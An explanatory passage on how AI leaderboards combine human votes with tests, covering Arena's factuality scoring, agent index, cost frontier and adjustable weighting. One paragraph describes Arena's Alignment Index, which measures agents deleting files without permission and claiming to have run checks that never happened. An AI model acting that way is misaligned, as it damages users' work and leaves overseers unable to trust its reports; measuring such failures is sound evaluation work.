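Evaluators have combined votes with tests for years. SuperCLUE, a 2023 benchmark for Chinese-language models, combined votes from a public model-comparison site with open-ended questions and multiple-choice versions of the same questions. SuperCLUE found that multiple-choice accuracy alone did not reflect people's preferences among open-ended answers, but that multiple-choice and open-ended results together helped predict users' preferences.

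The University of Hong Kong's business school ranks models using methods that vary with the task. According to its *Evaluation Strategy*, an algorithm, an LLM judge or a human expert may mark the answers, and the score may be accuracy, an average rating from 1 to 7, or an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons. This suits each task well, since an answer key works well for arithmetic but not for an essay, but it makes an overall total harder to interpret. Even converting one rating to a percentage involves a choice, because a 4 on the 1-to-7 scale is 57% if it is divided by 7 and 50% if 1 counts as zero.

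Arena's Factuality ranking combines votes with an automatic measure. Arena picks contests at random, extracts the checkable claims from each answer, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle", and a bigger margin counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality a default weight of 25%.

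Turning both measures into contests puts them on the same scale. With only two models, the composite win rate is the weighted average of their win rates in votes and in factuality battles. If factuality has a weight of 25% and A wins 60% of votes, B has to win more than 80% of the factuality battles to overtake it. If A wins only 52% of votes, B needs just over 56%. Leading models have very close vote scores, so a 25% weight can easily decide their order.

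In Arena's data, votes and factuality had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the top models in the vote ranking lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models gained or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. A buyer who needs accurate answers would learn more from these changes than from the combined ranking.

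However, the scoring can favor answers that say little. Because it averages over claims, an answer with one trivial true claim beats an answer with ten useful claims of which one is false. An answer with no checkable claims gets a tie if its rival's claims are mostly true. Arena relies on the votes to penalize such caution, which is reasonable when the scoring has a weight of 25% but would work badly at 90%.

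### Arena's measures for agents

Arena's agent ranking, launched in June 2026, averages signals from real sessions instead of counting votes. One signal is whether the user confirmed that a task succeeded. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and measures how far each model's results differ from the average, so differences between users should even out.

Users confirm success by pressing a button, so, as with a thumbs-up, they can approve work that contains mistakes, such as a spreadsheet with a wrong formula. Their confirmation is still better evidence than a vote between two answers, because they were trying to get something done and could see the finished work.

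How Arena defined the signals mattered as much as how it weighted them. The original steerability score counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit and one that made many had more chances to do well. Arena changed the score on 30 September so that getting things right the first time counts. On 12 October it made a similar change to its score for handling command-line errors, and many models moved in the ranking. Scores under the old and new definitions aren't comparable, even for the same model.

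By November, the agent index combined four signals: task completion, praise versus complaints, steerability and reliability with command-line tools. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November shows how much an average can hide:

| Model (all at Max setting) | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1487 | 1338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1380 | 1334 | $8.60 |
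| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1329 | 1346 | $8.38 |

Fable leads the index by 107 points, but Sonnet is slightly ahead on task completion and costs a quarter as much. Nearly all of Fable's lead must come from the other three signals. The index overstates what Fable would add for a team that mainly wants its tasks finished, though Fable may be worth the money if the team's developers spend hours correcting the agent.

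Arena keeps its safety measure separate from this index. The Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, covers what Arena calls unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The failures found include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that never took place. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and put GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th on the Coding Index six weeks later, so the two indexes can rank the same model differently.

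Keeping them separate seems right, because an average would let an agent make up for deleting someone's files by finishing more tasks, which few users would accept. Models are also hard to rank on rare failures. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model had about 3,300. For a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions, two models would then have to differ by about half a percentage point for the difference to be clearly more than noise.

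### Alternatives to one number

An evaluator can set a minimum test score and rank the models that pass by votes. With a minimum of 55, A wins. With a minimum of 65, A fails and B wins, and with a minimum of 72, only C is left. The choice of minimum decides the winner just as the choice of weight does, but a minimum is often easier to justify. A hospital may be able to say how many wrong answers about medicines it can tolerate, but would struggle to say how many vote points a wrong answer is worth. Adding D or E doesn't change the result.

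Requiring a minimum test score can exclude one model and keep another that scored almost the same. On a 500-question test, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about four points, so a model that passes a minimum of 68% might fail on a different set of questions. It makes sense to retest borderline models on more questions before excluding them.

Another option is to show only the models that no other model beats on both measures. In the example with all five models, this removes D and E and leaves A, B and C. It needs no weights or minimums, and the list always includes the best choice for someone who cares only about these two measures. But the reader still has to choose from the list, which grows quickly as measures are added. If 20 models' ranks on two measures were unrelated, an average of 3.6 models would remain. With a third unrelated measure, the average would be 7.3.

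Arena uses this approach for cost. Of the 59 coding agents it could plot in November, 15 had no rival that was both better and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra was not among them because Gemini 4 Neon scored 14 points more and cost about a dollar less per task. Because the gap is that small and Neon's score is still preliminary, Astra's exclusion may be due to chance. An evaluator should drop a model only when a rival beats it by more than the margin of error.

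Readers can also set the weights themselves. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interactive leaderboard from 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models. Users choose types of prompt and how much each counts, and the ranking changes to match. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those contests. A law firm has good reason to give programming prompts and greetings less weight.

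Ten people tried the tool, and Jung and colleagues conclude that it made the ranking more transparent and helped people judge models for their own needs. A trial of that size can show that such a tool is usable, but not that it leads to better choices. The tool also reweights only votes, so a version that covered tests too would need a second slider to set how much votes count relative to tests.

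Finer categories give noisier results because each model appears in fewer contests. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 8 broad topics, 53 narrower ones and 400 small clusters. On average, a model appears in about 640 contests in a broad topic, 97 in a narrower one and 13 in a cluster, so the standard errors of its win rate are about 2, 5 and 14 percentage points. A ranking that puts all the weight on one small cluster therefore mostly reflects luck.

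Adjustable weights also let a manager who already prefers model A move the slider until A comes first. To prevent this, a team can agree on its weights before anyone sees the ranking. It can then check how much the weights would have to change to produce a different winner. In the original example, B wins at any vote weight between one third and two thirds, so people who disagree quite strongly about the value of votes can still agree on B.
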